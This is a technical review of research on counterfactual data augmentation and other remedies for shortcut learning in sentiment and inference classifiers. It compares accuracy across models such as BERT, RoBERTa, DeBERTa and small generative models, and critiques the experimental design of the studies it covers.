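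Removing a model's shortcuts on a different task does not reliably help with sentiment either. Ravuru and Srivastava tested six treatments for shortcuts in natural language inference models. They used the models to classify SST-2 without any sentiment training, by scoring how strongly each sentence entailed a statement of the label. An untreated model scored 81.2%. One treatment, which trains a second time with more emphasis on the examples the first model got wrong, raised the score to 83.2%. The other five changed it by less than a percentage point in either direction.

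Repeating Joshi and He's experiment on sentiment data, with models trained on one type of revision and tested on another, would settle the question for sentiment. Sen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for sexism and hate speech but had to leave out sentiment because almost every IMDb revision changes an emotional word. The experiment would therefore need new revisions, with some workers allowed to change only negations and others only opinion words.

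## Transfer to other domains

Genre words such as "romance" and "horror" are of little use to a model when it moves from film reviews to product reviews. If counterfactual training makes a model rely on opinion words instead, it should transfer better. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by applying models trained on IMDb reviews to Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, without further training. The augmented models had trained on 1,700 original reviews and their 1,700 revisions, and the size-matched baselines on 3,400 originals. The table gives percentage accuracy for the baseline, then for the augmented model.

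| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 / 77.1 | 61.2 / 66.5 | 81.8 / 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 / 82.6 | 64.6 / 73.9 | 77.5 / 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 / 78.4 | 69.5 / 70.0 | 82.0 / 87.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 / 82.7 | 55.3 / 68.7 | 78.0 / 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 / 85.1 | 79.3 / 82.9 | 85.3 / 89.4 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp, although the same training lowered its accuracy on original IMDb reviews by 1.7 points. The Bi-LSTM gained 16.8, 13.4 and 8.2 points on the same three datasets. The only drop was 0.7 points, for the ELMo model on Amazon.

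The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The three test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so accuracy depended partly on which label a model tended to predict. If 80% of the reviews are positive, a model that classifies 90% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones correctly scores 84%, while a model with the two rates swapped scores 66%. Both would score 75% on a balanced set.

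*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on balanced test sets, without the ELMo model. The next table shows the gains in percentage points, first for the original experiment and then for the repeat.

| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 2.4 / 4.8 | 5.3 / 3.7 | 5.8 / 3.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.7 / 4.3 | 9.3 / 8.7 | 12.1 / 4.0 |
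| Bi-LSTM | 16.8 / 2.5 | 13.4 / 7.5 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| BERT | 5.1 / 3.3 | 3.6 / 10.2 | 4.1 / 2.3 |

All 12 gains are still positive, but most are smaller. The naive Bayes classifier had the same design in both experiments, so the new test sets probably explain most of the drop in its Amazon gain. The Bi-LSTM results are harder to compare because the second network was larger and had an attention layer. Its baseline scored 50.7% on balanced tweets, about the same as guessing. BERT's Twitter gain grew only because its baseline did worse (72.6% instead of 79.3%), while the augmented model scored almost the same as before.

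### Why ignoring the genre might help

Kaushik and colleagues explain the gains with a small linear model:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = a x_1 + u_y.$$

For film reviews, $x_1$ is the opinion a review expresses, $x_2$ is the film's genre and $y$ is the label. The genre has no effect on the label, but it correlates with the opinion because both depend on a common cause $z$, such as a studio that makes good romances and bad horror films. The $u$ terms are independent random noise.

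If the classifier measures the opinion exactly, least squares gives the genre a weight of zero. Now suppose that it measures the opinion with an error of variance $e$. When $a$, $b$, $c$ and all the other variances equal 1, the weights are

$$\text{opinion: } \frac{3}{3+2e}, \qquad \text{genre: } \frac{e}{3+2e}.$$

With $e = 1$, the opinion has a weight of 0.6 and the genre 0.2, because the genre has become useful as a second, indirect measurement of the opinion. Real reviews are not garbled this way, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of reviews represents their content imperfectly, which has a similar effect.

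Counterfactual augmentation removes the correlation between genre and sentiment, so the classifier gives genre no weight, no matter how poorly it measures the opinion. Ignoring genre won't always help in a new domain. As Kaushik and colleagues point out, a genre shortcut learned from book reviews could fail on reviews of kitchen appliances but still work on reviews of audiobooks.

### Replacing parts of the training text with noise

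In the linear model, if errors in measuring the opinion move weight to the genre, errors in measuring the genre should move some of it back, even without counterfactual examples. With $e = 1$ and an equal error on the genre, the genre's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.125, and the opinion's rises from 0.6 to 0.625.

To test this, Kaushik and colleagues took the 1,700 original reviews and replaced words with random ones from the vocabulary. In one version they replaced the passages that the crowdworkers had edited, and in the other they replaced everything else. They trained models on the garbled reviews, tested them on intact text, and averaged the results of five runs.

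| Model | Training text | IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Intact | 87.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| SVM | Edited passages replaced | 76.7 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM | Everything else replaced | 78.0 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT | Intact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT | Edited passages replaced | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT | Everything else replaced | 71.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

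The SVM behaved as predicted. Without the edited passages, its accuracy on Yelp fell by about 28 points, to little better than chance. Without the rest of the text, it lost almost 10 points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp and nearly 4 on both Amazon and Twitter. This happened even though the second treatment destroyed more text, since the edited passages are usually less than half of a review.

BERT did not behave as predicted. When noise replaced everything but the edited passages, it lost 13.6 points on Yelp, 14.4 on Amazon and 17.7 on Twitter, about as much as on IMDb, possibly because BERT learned from fluent text and handles long runs of random words poorly. Replacing only 10% of the unedited words raised its Yelp accuracy from 83.7% to 85.4%, but small amounts of noise also helped where the theory gives no reason to expect a gain. When Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment with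 words that a gradient-based method had marked as important, replacing 10% of the marked words raised Yelp accuracy to 88.3%, and replacing 10% of the unmarked words raised it to 88.0%.

The SVM's gain did not recur with a second set of film reviews, in which people had highlighted the passages that justified the label. Replacing everything outside the highlights lowered its accuracy on Yelp from 76.2% to 61.6%. The same change lowered the accuracy of Longformer, a pretrained encoder for long texts, from 88.6% to 84.7%, while replacing the highlighted passages instead lowered it to 62.2%. The experiments give good evidence that the passages people highlight contain most of what transfers, but much weaker evidence that replacing the rest improves transfer.

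### Human edits and style transfer

If the edits help only because they reverse the sentiment, a program that reverses it should help just as much. Kaushik and colleagues tried four style-transfer programs, which rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment while trying to keep its content. They trained the same four kinds of model on the original and rewritten reviews together.

Human revisions beat all four programs for every model on every outside test set. BERT's accuracy on Amazon was 83.3% with human revisions, 61.8% to 78.4% with the programs' versions, and 80.0% with the same amount of original data (the size-matched baseline). The programs' versions beat that baseline in only eight of the 48 comparisons Kaushik and colleagues report, although the researchers write that this happens often. Four of those eight are for the Bi-LSTM on Twitter, where the baseline's accuracy was about chance.

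The programs, which date from 2017 to 2020, worked on one sentence at a time and cut off any sentence longer than 30 tokens, so a rewritten review could lose part of its content. The comparison shows that poor edits can be worse than no edits, but it gives little evidence about edits from current language models.

### Edited text or fresh text

Huang and colleagues compared edited training text with freshly collected text for natural language inference. They trained RoBERTa on three data sets: 1,700 original SNLI pairs, the same pairs plus about 6,600 edited versions, and 8,300 unedited pairs. They sampled the unedited set five times and ran training 20 times per condition with varying settings. They tested the models on about 20,000 examples from MNLI, whose sentences come from ten other sources.

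Training on the 1,700 originals plus the edits worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on 8,300 unedited pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text explains both findings. The unedited set contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, the edited set 42,500, and the originals 21,500. An edited sentence repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a new sentence. If writing a new example takes workers about as long as editing an old one, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

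In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) ran a sentiment control with fresh text from a different source. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on the full IMDb training set of 25,000 reviews, either alone or with 1,700 additional texts. To edit a review, their own method searches eight million review sentences for passages with the opposite sentiment, reduces these to keywords, and prompts GPT-3 to rewrite the review using some of them. The table shows percentage accuracy. The tweets come from Sentiment140, and the last column is the IMDb contrast set.

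| Added to the IMDb reviews | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Amazon film reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Human revisions | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3 edits without the search | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| Retrieved passages without editing | 74.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 79.3 |
| CORE edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

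The apparent harm from fresh reviews is strange. They made up about 6% of the training data and were genuine film reviews, yet accuracy on SST-2 dropped by more than 11 points while accuracy on the IMDb test set hardly changed. A surplus of positive reviews is an unlikely cause, because even if all 1,700 had been positive, the share of positive labels would have risen only from 50% to 53%. Until someone repeats this control, it is safer to compare the model trained with edits to the one trained without additional texts. Their training sets are also close in size, since the edits add only 7%. In this comparison, human edits raised accuracy by 0.5 points on Twitter, 3.6 on SST-2 and 1.3 on Yelp.

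The retrieved passages share almost no wording with the reviews they are paired with, so they are not minimal edits, yet they helped on SST-2 and Yelp as much as human revisions did. But they lowered accuracy on the contrast set, where human revisions raised it by more than 5 points. Close pairs therefore seem to matter for telling apart near-identical reviews, but some of the gain in other domains may come from adding varied and strongly opinionated text.

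There are two more reasons to be cautious about CORE. Its search collection included Yelp reviews, so Yelp was not entirely new to the augmented model, although GPT-3's edits without the search did slightly better there. Dixit and colleagues also checked 100 of the edited IMDb reviews and found that 41% had the wrong label. At that rate, the edits would add about 700 wrong labels to a training set of 26,700, which may be too few to do DeBERTa much harm.

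Huang and colleagues and Dixit and colleagues may have reached different answers because they used edits differently. Edits made up about four-fifths of Huang and colleagues' augmented set, where they replaced fresh examples and made the text less varied. Dixit and colleagues added their edits without replacing any fresh examples. This can't be the whole explanation, since edits also replaced fresh reviews in the first sentiment experiments and still gave better results.

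The task probably matters more, since edits are more likely to be incomplete in inference than in sentiment. Opinion words in film reviews also tend to occur in reviews of restaurants and appliances. Pretraining may contribute too, since Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, and in Joshi and He's inference experiments, human edits lowered RoBERTa's out-of-domain accuracy but left BERT's about the same.

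### Stronger models and equal amounts of data

With the amount of training data held equal, Sen and colleagues also tested their models on 2,104 positive and negative tweets. Training on half originals and half revisions raised macro F1 from 0.83 to 0.85 for BERT and from 0.58 to 0.74 for a bag-of-words classifier (logistic regression). The bag-of-words classifier lost 5 points on IMDb itself, about as much as BERT had. When they varied the mixture for the bag-of-words classifier, its performance on IMDb fell steadily as the share of revisions grew. Its performance on tweets was best with about equal numbers of originals and revisions and declined after that, perhaps because the classifier began to learn the editors' habits.

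Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, compared several kinds of edits under the same conditions. They trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from IMDb reviews, either all original or with 2,203 edits among them, and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. Their own edits are looser than the crowdworkers'. A program picks out the things a sentence mentions, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on positive or only on negative film sentences then writes a new sentence that must mention them. In the version shown here, the new sentence also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original.

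| Source of the edits | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 90.4 | 77.9 | 94.7 |
| Yang and colleagues' program | 90.0 | 77.0 | 93.2 |
| Wang and Culotta's antonyms | 91.0 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2 with required words | 91.9 | 78.7 | 94.8 |
| Human revisions | 91.9 | 80.3 | 94.5 |

Human revisions clearly helped on Amazon and Twitter. Based on the variation between seeds, the margin of error is about 0.8 points for the Twitter gain and 0.4 points for the Yelp difference, so the Yelp difference could be zero. Howard and colleagues roughly doubled the training set by adding all the human revisions to all the originals. Accuracy then rose to 81.3% on Twitter but fell to 93.9% on Yelp, below that of the model trained without revisions.

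The results for Yang and colleagues' program show why the size of the baseline's training set matters. In their experiment, adding 1,700 filtered edits to 1,700 reviews raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp by 3.6 points. In a later test that compared equal amounts of training data, edits from the same program lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp by 1.5 points. The two tests also differed in model and text length, but the earlier gain included whatever BERT would have learned from another 1,700 ordinary reviews.

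Training on GPT-2's edits worked about as well as training on human ones on Amazon and less well on Twitter. Howard and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-2's edits by hand and found that only about half had reversed the sentiment. Some resemblance to the original still helped. Without the required words, GPT-2 produced sentences that had little to do with the originals, and training on these gave lower accuracy on all three outside sets. Producing more edits per sentence kept improving accuracy on the contrast set but not on Amazon.

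Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, tried to reduce the amount of labelling people must do. They used Polyjuice, a program that edits sentences in eight ways, such as negating them or inserting words. An edit may or may not change the label: "This movie is full of grace" can become "full of mistakes" or "full of finesse". A second classifier therefore takes the original sentence, its label and the edited version, and predicts the new label. People label only 10% of the edited data, and the method favours edits the models are uncertain about, because these should improve the models most.

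When the training sentences came from SST-2, the method reduced errors on IMDb, Amazon, Twitter and Yelp by 14% to 21%, about as much as when humans labeled all the edits. A model with 90% accuracy would gain only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points from such a reduction. Some edits keep the original sentence's label, so the method is broader than counterfactual augmentation.

Fan and colleagues changed the training objective rather than the edits, adding constraints to counter the neglect of unedited features. They reported out-of-domain improvements of 1.0% to 5.9%.

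The next table compares the results for pretrained encoders. Each cell gives the change in percentage points and, in brackets, the change in the number of errors.

| Experiment | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | Size-matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues, BERT, human revisions | +5.1 (−26%) | +3.6 (−17%) | +4.1 (−28%) | Yes |
| Kaushik and colleagues, repeat on balanced tests | +3.3 (−17%) | +10.2 (−37%) | +2.3 (−15%) | Yes |
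| Sen and colleagues, BERT, human revisions | – | +2 in F1 | – | Yes |
| Howard and colleagues, RoBERTa, human revisions | +1.5 (−16%) | +2.4 (−11%) | −0.2 (+4%) | Yes |
| Howard and colleagues, RoBERTa, GPT-2 edits | +1.5 (−16%) | +0.8 (−4%) | +0.1 (−1%) | Yes |
| Dixit and colleagues, DeBERTa, human revisions | – | +0.5 (−2%) | +1.3 (−13%) | Nearly (7% more data) |
| Dixit and colleagues, DeBERTa, CORE edits | – | +2.8 (−11%) | +2.0 (−20%) | Nearly (7% more data) |
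| Balashankar and colleagues, Polyjuice edits | (−14% to −21%) | (−14% to −21%) | (−14% to −21%) | Not specified for this range |

With human revisions, BERT usually gained between 2 and 5 points, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa gained about 2 at most. Better pretraining is a likely reason, but the later models also had more training data, and Howard and colleagues used single sentences, so the table can't separate these influences. The gains are also smaller partly because the later models made fewer errors to begin with. On Amazon, human revisions removed about the same share of errors from RoBERTa as from BERT in the repeat experiment. On Yelp, however, they removed none of RoBERTa's errors.

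### New subjects and new styles of writing

A new domain can differ in subject, writing style, or both. Yelp and Amazon reviews differ from IMDb reviews mainly in subject. SST-2 also covers films, but it consists of short extracts from professional critics' reviews instead of long reviews by ordinary viewers. Tweets usually differ in both subject and style.

A good pretrained encoder handles a new subject well. Howard and colleagues' RoBERTa model, trained only on original film sentences, scored 94.7% on Yelp, higher than its 93.2% on IMDb's own test set, so counterfactual training had almost no lost accuracy to recover there. The model scored slightly lower on products, at 90.4%, and training with the counterfactual revisions improved that result. The experiments on adversarial domain adaptation also changed only the subject, from one category of Amazon products to another, with mixed results.

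A new style can lower accuracy more than a new topic. Dixit and colleagues' DeBERTa model scored 91.0% on IMDb and 90.0% on Yelp but only 84.6% on SST-2, which is also about films but consists of single sentences. Human revisions recovered more than half of that gap, although they are as long as the original reviews and so could not have taught the model to read short texts. One possible explanation is that they taught the model to give opinion words more weight. A long review offers many clues to its label, so a model can often classify it correctly from weak ones, but a single sentence may contain only one opinion word. Howard and colleagues trained on sentences, and their RoBERTa baseline scored 90.3% on SST-2. Human revisions added only 0.7 points.

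Tweets were the hardest for every encoder in these comparisons, though Amazon was nearly as hard for BERT in one case. A gain on tweets alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has adapted to the subject or the style, but the weights of Sen and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier give some indication. After training on original reviews, its 20 strongest negative words included "horror", "plot", "script" and "minutes", most of which are of little use for tweets. After training with revisions, these words dropped out of the top 20 and "not" became one of the strongest.

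The classifier's published F1 for positive tweets rose from 0.71 to 0.77. Given the rise in macro F1, its F1 for negative tweets must have risen from about 0.45 to 0.71. Most of the improvement came from recognising complaints that had nothing to do with films. This gain came from dropping film vocabulary and required no knowledge of how people write on Twitter.

Comparing tweets about films with tweets about other things would separate the influence of style from that of subject more cleanly. The benefit of revisions would have to come from the style if they helped equally with both kinds of tweets, and from the subject if they helped only with tweets about other things.

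All these experiments used English, so they don't show whether the gains transfer to other languages. A bag-of-words classifier trained on English reviews has no weights for Spanish words, so removing its shortcuts can't help it classify Spanish reviews. A multilingual encoder could carry over what it learned about opinions, but it could also carry over a genre shortcut, since it may represent the Spanish and English words for "horror" similarly. Spanish film reviews would therefore be a better first test than Spanish product reviews, because they contain the genre words that the shortcut relies on.

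## Newer language models and competing remedies

On revised reviews, BERT gained fewer percentage points from counterfactual training than older models did. In natural language inference, counterfactual training lowered RoBERTa's out-of-domain accuracy and left BERT's about the same. If better pretraining keeps shrinking the benefit, editing reviews for training will eventually cost more than it is worth, especially if a cheaper remedy works as well.

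### CoBA on four model families

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the benefit of counterfactual training across BERT, DeBERTaV3, T5 and ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024. It uses a looser definition of a counterfactual example than usual. The new text must have the opposite label and keep the suspected shortcut words, but it can otherwise differ a good deal from the original.

1. GPT-4o-mini breaks a review into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger", "feels" and "incredibly fresh".
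2. Five trained classifiers each contribute the five words that most affect their prediction. Words chosen by a majority count as deciding the sentiment, and the other chosen words count as possible shortcuts.
3. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the triples with deciding words to reverse the sentiment, and leaves those with possible shortcuts alone.
4. The program shuffles the remaining triples, deletes a few and swaps gendered words. GPT-4o-mini then turns the triples back into a review.

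The vote can catch shortcuts that only one model uses. In a favourable review of a Nancy Drew film, for example, BERT treated "Nancy" as the most important word. But if most of the classifiers relied on "horror", the vote would count it as a deciding word, and GPT-4o-mini could edit it out instead of keeping it in a review with the opposite label.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test sets, first for SST-2 and then for IMDb. AugGPT paraphrases texts without changing their labels. The human revisions come from Kaushik and colleagues and exist only for IMDb.

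| Model | No augmentation | AugGPT | Human revisions | CoBA | Gain from CoBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8 / 91.5 | 94.2 / 92.2 | – / 93.2 | 94.9 / 95.4 | +2.1 / +3.9 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 94.0 / 91.6 | 95.4 / 94.0 | – / 93.8 | 96.5 / 94.1 | +2.5 / +2.5 |
| T5 | 94.5 / 92.3 | 95.7 / 94.2 | – / 95.1 | 96.2 / 95.3 | +1.7 / +3.0 |
| ModernBERT | 93.8 / 94.1 | 95.1 / 95.1 | – / 97.2 | 96.2 / 96.9 | +2.4 / +2.8 |

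The newer models benefited about as much as BERT. On IMDb, CoBA removed 46% of BERT's errors and 47% of ModernBERT's. However, the models without augmentation trained on less text, so AugGPT is the fairer comparison. Its paraphrasing alone accounted for 2.4 points of DeBERTaV3's 2.5-point gain on IMDb and 1.9 points of T5's 3.0-point gain.

An experiment with parts of the method switched off raises a similar doubt. BERT scored 94.9% on IMDb when GPT-4o-mini rebuilt reviews from their triples "without any modifications". Taken literally, this means rewording produced 3.4 points of the method's 3.9-point gain. But AugGPT, which also rewords reviews, raised BERT's score by only 0.7 points, so the rebuilt reviews may still have had their sentiment reversed. Shuffling the triples raised the score to 95.7%, slightly above the full method's score.

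The results also depend on the settings. With three classifiers voting instead of five, BERT scored 91.8% on SST-2, one percentage point below its accuracy without augmentation. The published gains come from the best setting, and they may overstate the benefit if Jin and colleagues used these same scores to choose it.

The scores in the table don't show whether the models relied less on shortcuts. To test this, Jin and colleagues ran BERT on the human revisions of IMDb reviews, where CoBA raised accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2% and AutoCAD raised it to 86.1%. Most of this gain probably reflects a weak baseline, because Kaushik and colleagues' BERT beat CoBA's result after training on 19,000 unedited reviews, scoring 88.3% on revised ones.

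The test outside the training distribution is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues trained on IMDb and reported AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. With SST-2 as the outside data, AUROC rose from 63.2% to 83.2% with CoBA and to 83.0% with AugGPT. With Yelp, it rose from 61.2% to 74.0% with CoBA and to 71.6% with AugGPT.

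These figures may not measure sentiment classification. Jin and colleagues compare them with results for ReAct, a method for detecting text from an unfamiliar source. They took those results from a benchmark of such methods, and if they calculated their own AUROC the same way, it measures how well the model can tell Yelp reviews from IMDb reviews. That would explain the low baseline, since ordinary encoders trained on IMDb usually label at least 85% of Yelp reviews correctly.

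### Generative models take shortcuts too

Small generative models can still learn shortcuts despite better pretraining. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models of about a billion parameters each, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, on two versions of SST-2 with planted shortcuts. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

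When 99% of the training sentences had the capitals shortcut, accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. The speaker labels reduced accuracy less, and Gemma still scored 84.2% with them. Even when only 90% of the training sentences had the capitals shortcut, Llama scored 14.4 points lower on unaltered sentences than on sentences where the shortcut worked, and Gemma scored 17.4 points lower.

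Singh explains the difference between the two shortcuts by how the models represent them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. Singh trained one probe to predict the sentiment and another to detect the shortcut, then compared their weights, $w_c$ and $w_s$:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{|w_c^\top w_s|}{\lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert w_s \rVert}.$$

An alignment of 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and 1 means they coincide. Alignment was much higher for capitals than for speaker labels, although the probes could easily detect both shortcuts.

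The test may explain part of the difference. SST-2 is normally distributed in lower case, so a model that relied only on the capitals shortcut would label every unaltered sentence positive and score about 50%, as Llama did. Unaltered sentences have no speaker label, however, so a model trained with the speaker-label shortcut has to rely on the words.

Singh also added a penalty on alignment to the training loss and compared this with Just Train Twice, which trains a second time with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. The table shows percentage accuracy on unaltered sentences after training on 10,000 examples, 99% of which contained the shortcut.

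| Shortcut and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Alignment penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Speaker labels, Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Speaker labels, Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |

Just Train Twice had few errors to upweight on capitals, because the first Llama model got only seven of its 10,000 training examples wrong. The results for the penalty need repeating before anyone relies on them, because they are unusually regular for separate training runs. The penalty gained exactly 10.0 points for both models on capitals, and again for both on an inference task, while the loss on speaker labels was exactly 0.2 points both times.

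How a generative model is used as a classifier also matters. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, tested the belief that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts than discriminative ones such as BERT, which predict the label directly. In its pure form, a generative classifier chooses the label under which the text itself is most probable:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y P(x \mid y).$$

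Kasa and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite SST-2 sentences in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most biased training set, 90% of the positive sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones in Shakespearean English, while the test sentences had random styles. They divided the test sentences into four groups by label and style and recorded the accuracy on the worst group, which was close to zero for the pure generative GPT-2 classifier and about 27% for BERT.

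Both models were therefore giving the style far too much weight. With a 90/10 split, Shakespearean English makes a negative label nine times as likely as a positive one. If the rest of a sentence's wording favours a positive label by 20 to 1, the combined odds are still about 2 to 1 for positive. Kasa and colleagues report overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from a test with four equal groups, because a score of zero on one group would limit the total to 75%.

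GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than their training objective, so Kasa and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on artificial data with two small networks of about 17,000 and 18,000 parameters. The generative network again did worse on the minority group. Kasa and colleagues suggest that a generative model has to learn everything that typically accompanies a label, including style, whereas a discriminative model can ignore whatever it doesn't need to predict the label.

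Prompted chat models usually work in a different order, reading the text first and then producing the label. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, GPT-2 models of two sizes that worked this way scored 53% and 54% on the worst group, clearly better than the pure generative classifiers. But models that read the text first can still learn shortcuts. The GPT-2 model that Eshuijs and colleagues trained on reviews with planted actors' names also read the review before choosing a label. They traced its errors to attention heads in the later layers, which responded to the name and shifted the prediction before the model had processed the whole review.

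*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), which included Yelp among its data sets, likewise found that small language models, large ones and models trained for robustness were all vulnerable to planted shortcuts. None of the experiments on Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 described here tested counterfactual training. It should work in principle, since rewriting a negative sentence in capitals as a positive one, and keeping the capitals, breaks the link between capitals and the label.

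### What is known about current large models

There appears to be no published test of a current large language model, prompted or fine-tuned, on the IMDb contrast set or on revised reviews. The newest models tested date from 2023 and have up to 13 billion parameters. The best of them scored 95.7% on the contrast set, so today's much stronger models probably make few errors that counterfactual training could correct, though they could still rely on a rare name as a shortcut.

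Language models can write contrast sets, but these are not a good substitute for human-written ones. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), a classifier scored 93.35% on original IMDb reviews and 95.4% on GPT-4o's edited versions, so the edits were no harder than ordinary reviews. The classifier scored 84.76% on edits by the weaker Llama 2 13B, but that model may also have failed to reverse the sentiment more often, and those failures would count as classifier errors.

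Retraining has become less common as models have grown. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, found that researchers rarely fine-tune large models to remove shortcuts and mostly use methods that leave the weights unchanged. A drawback, according to another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), is that such methods may require extra computation every time the model runs.

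### Averaging over edited inputs

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the text to be classified instead of the training data. Their edits change the shortcut and keep the label, unlike the counterfactual examples used in training. An editing program produces one version of the text for each value $s$ of the shortcut, such as each actor's name. The model classifies every version, and the method averages the results:

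$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s \, p\big(\text{positive} \mid x_s\big),$$

where $x_s$ is the version with value $s$ and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1.

Suppose 95% of the positive training reviews name Morgan Freeman and 5% name Adam Sandler, with the shares reversed for negative reviews. Naming Freeman then multiplies the odds of a positive label by 19, and naming Sandler divides them by 19. If the rest of a review's wording justifies a 0.70 probability of a positive label, a model that has learned the correlation predicts 0.98 with Freeman and 0.11 with Sandler. Averaging the two predictions with equal weights gives 0.54, whichever actor the reviewer named.

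The review now gets the correct label, but with too little confidence. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, fixed weights rank texts as well as the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut. They also offer a second version, which can correct the confidence by setting the weights according to the probability the model assigns to each edited text. A third version, Select-CTTA, checks the probabilities on unlabelled texts and switches to equal weights if they look unreliable.

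The experiments used six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters and did not test sentiment. One task was to grade a maths solution that was followed by a user's opinion of it. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals in biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The models were trained on data with a 95% correlation between the shortcut and the label, and tested on data with the correlation reversed. The table shows average AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1. "Balanced training" means fine-tuning on data without the correlation.

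| Training | Task | No remedy | Select-CTTA | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the text and the label | Maths | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| On the text and the label | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| On the label only | Maths | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| On the label only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Without any fine-tuning, the method raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations, where the models already relied less on gender.

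The gains could carry over to a sentiment shortcut that is easy to edit, such as an actor's name. If there are thousands of possible names, the editor could replace each with "the actor", much as Matton and colleagues remove references to gender in one variant. Genre is harder to edit, because turning a horror film review into a romance review would mean rewriting most of it, which might change the opinions.

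### Removing topics from the representation

CURE, the method of Kocak and colleagues, targets topics, which are hard to edit out of a text. GPT-4o first labels each training review with its main concept, such as acting or plot, and merges similar concepts. The method then trains several small networks on top of a frozen encoder:

1. A concept classifier learns to identify the concept from the encoder's vector for the review.
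2. An extractor learns to change the vector so that the concept classifier can only guess. A second network tries to reconstruct the original vector, which discourages the extractor from discarding everything else.
3. A further network learns to give the original and the extracted vectors similar representations, and the sentiment classifier trains on its output.

The second network matters a good deal. Without it, RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp reviews with balanced concepts fell from 91.50% to 79.75%.

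Kocak and colleagues trained models on reviews whose concepts were unevenly distributed between positive and negative labels. They tested them on similar reviews and on reviews whose concepts were balanced across the labels. Each cell gives percentage accuracy, first with ordinary training and then with CURE.

| Model | IMDb, uneven | IMDb, balanced | Yelp, uneven | Yelp, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
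| DistilBERT | 84.00 / 85.50 | 81.67 / 84.00 | 94.75 / 95.25 | 89.75 / 92.00 |
| MPNet | 87.33 / 88.83 | 79.33 / 81.50 | 92.75 / 95.00 | 89.00 / 90.75 |
| RoBERTa | 88.50 / 89.67 | 78.83 / 83.50 | 93.75 / 94.75 | 89.25 / 91.50 |

CURE raised scores in all twelve comparisons, by 1.8 to 4.7 points on balanced reviews. RAZOR, which has GPT-3.5 rewrite the training texts, scored lower than CURE in five of the six balanced comparisons and tied in the other. The gains are small, and the test sets seem to be small too. The balanced IMDb scores are all multiples of one-sixth of a percentage point, as they would be for a test set of 600 reviews, in which a gain of 2.3 points is only 14 reviews.

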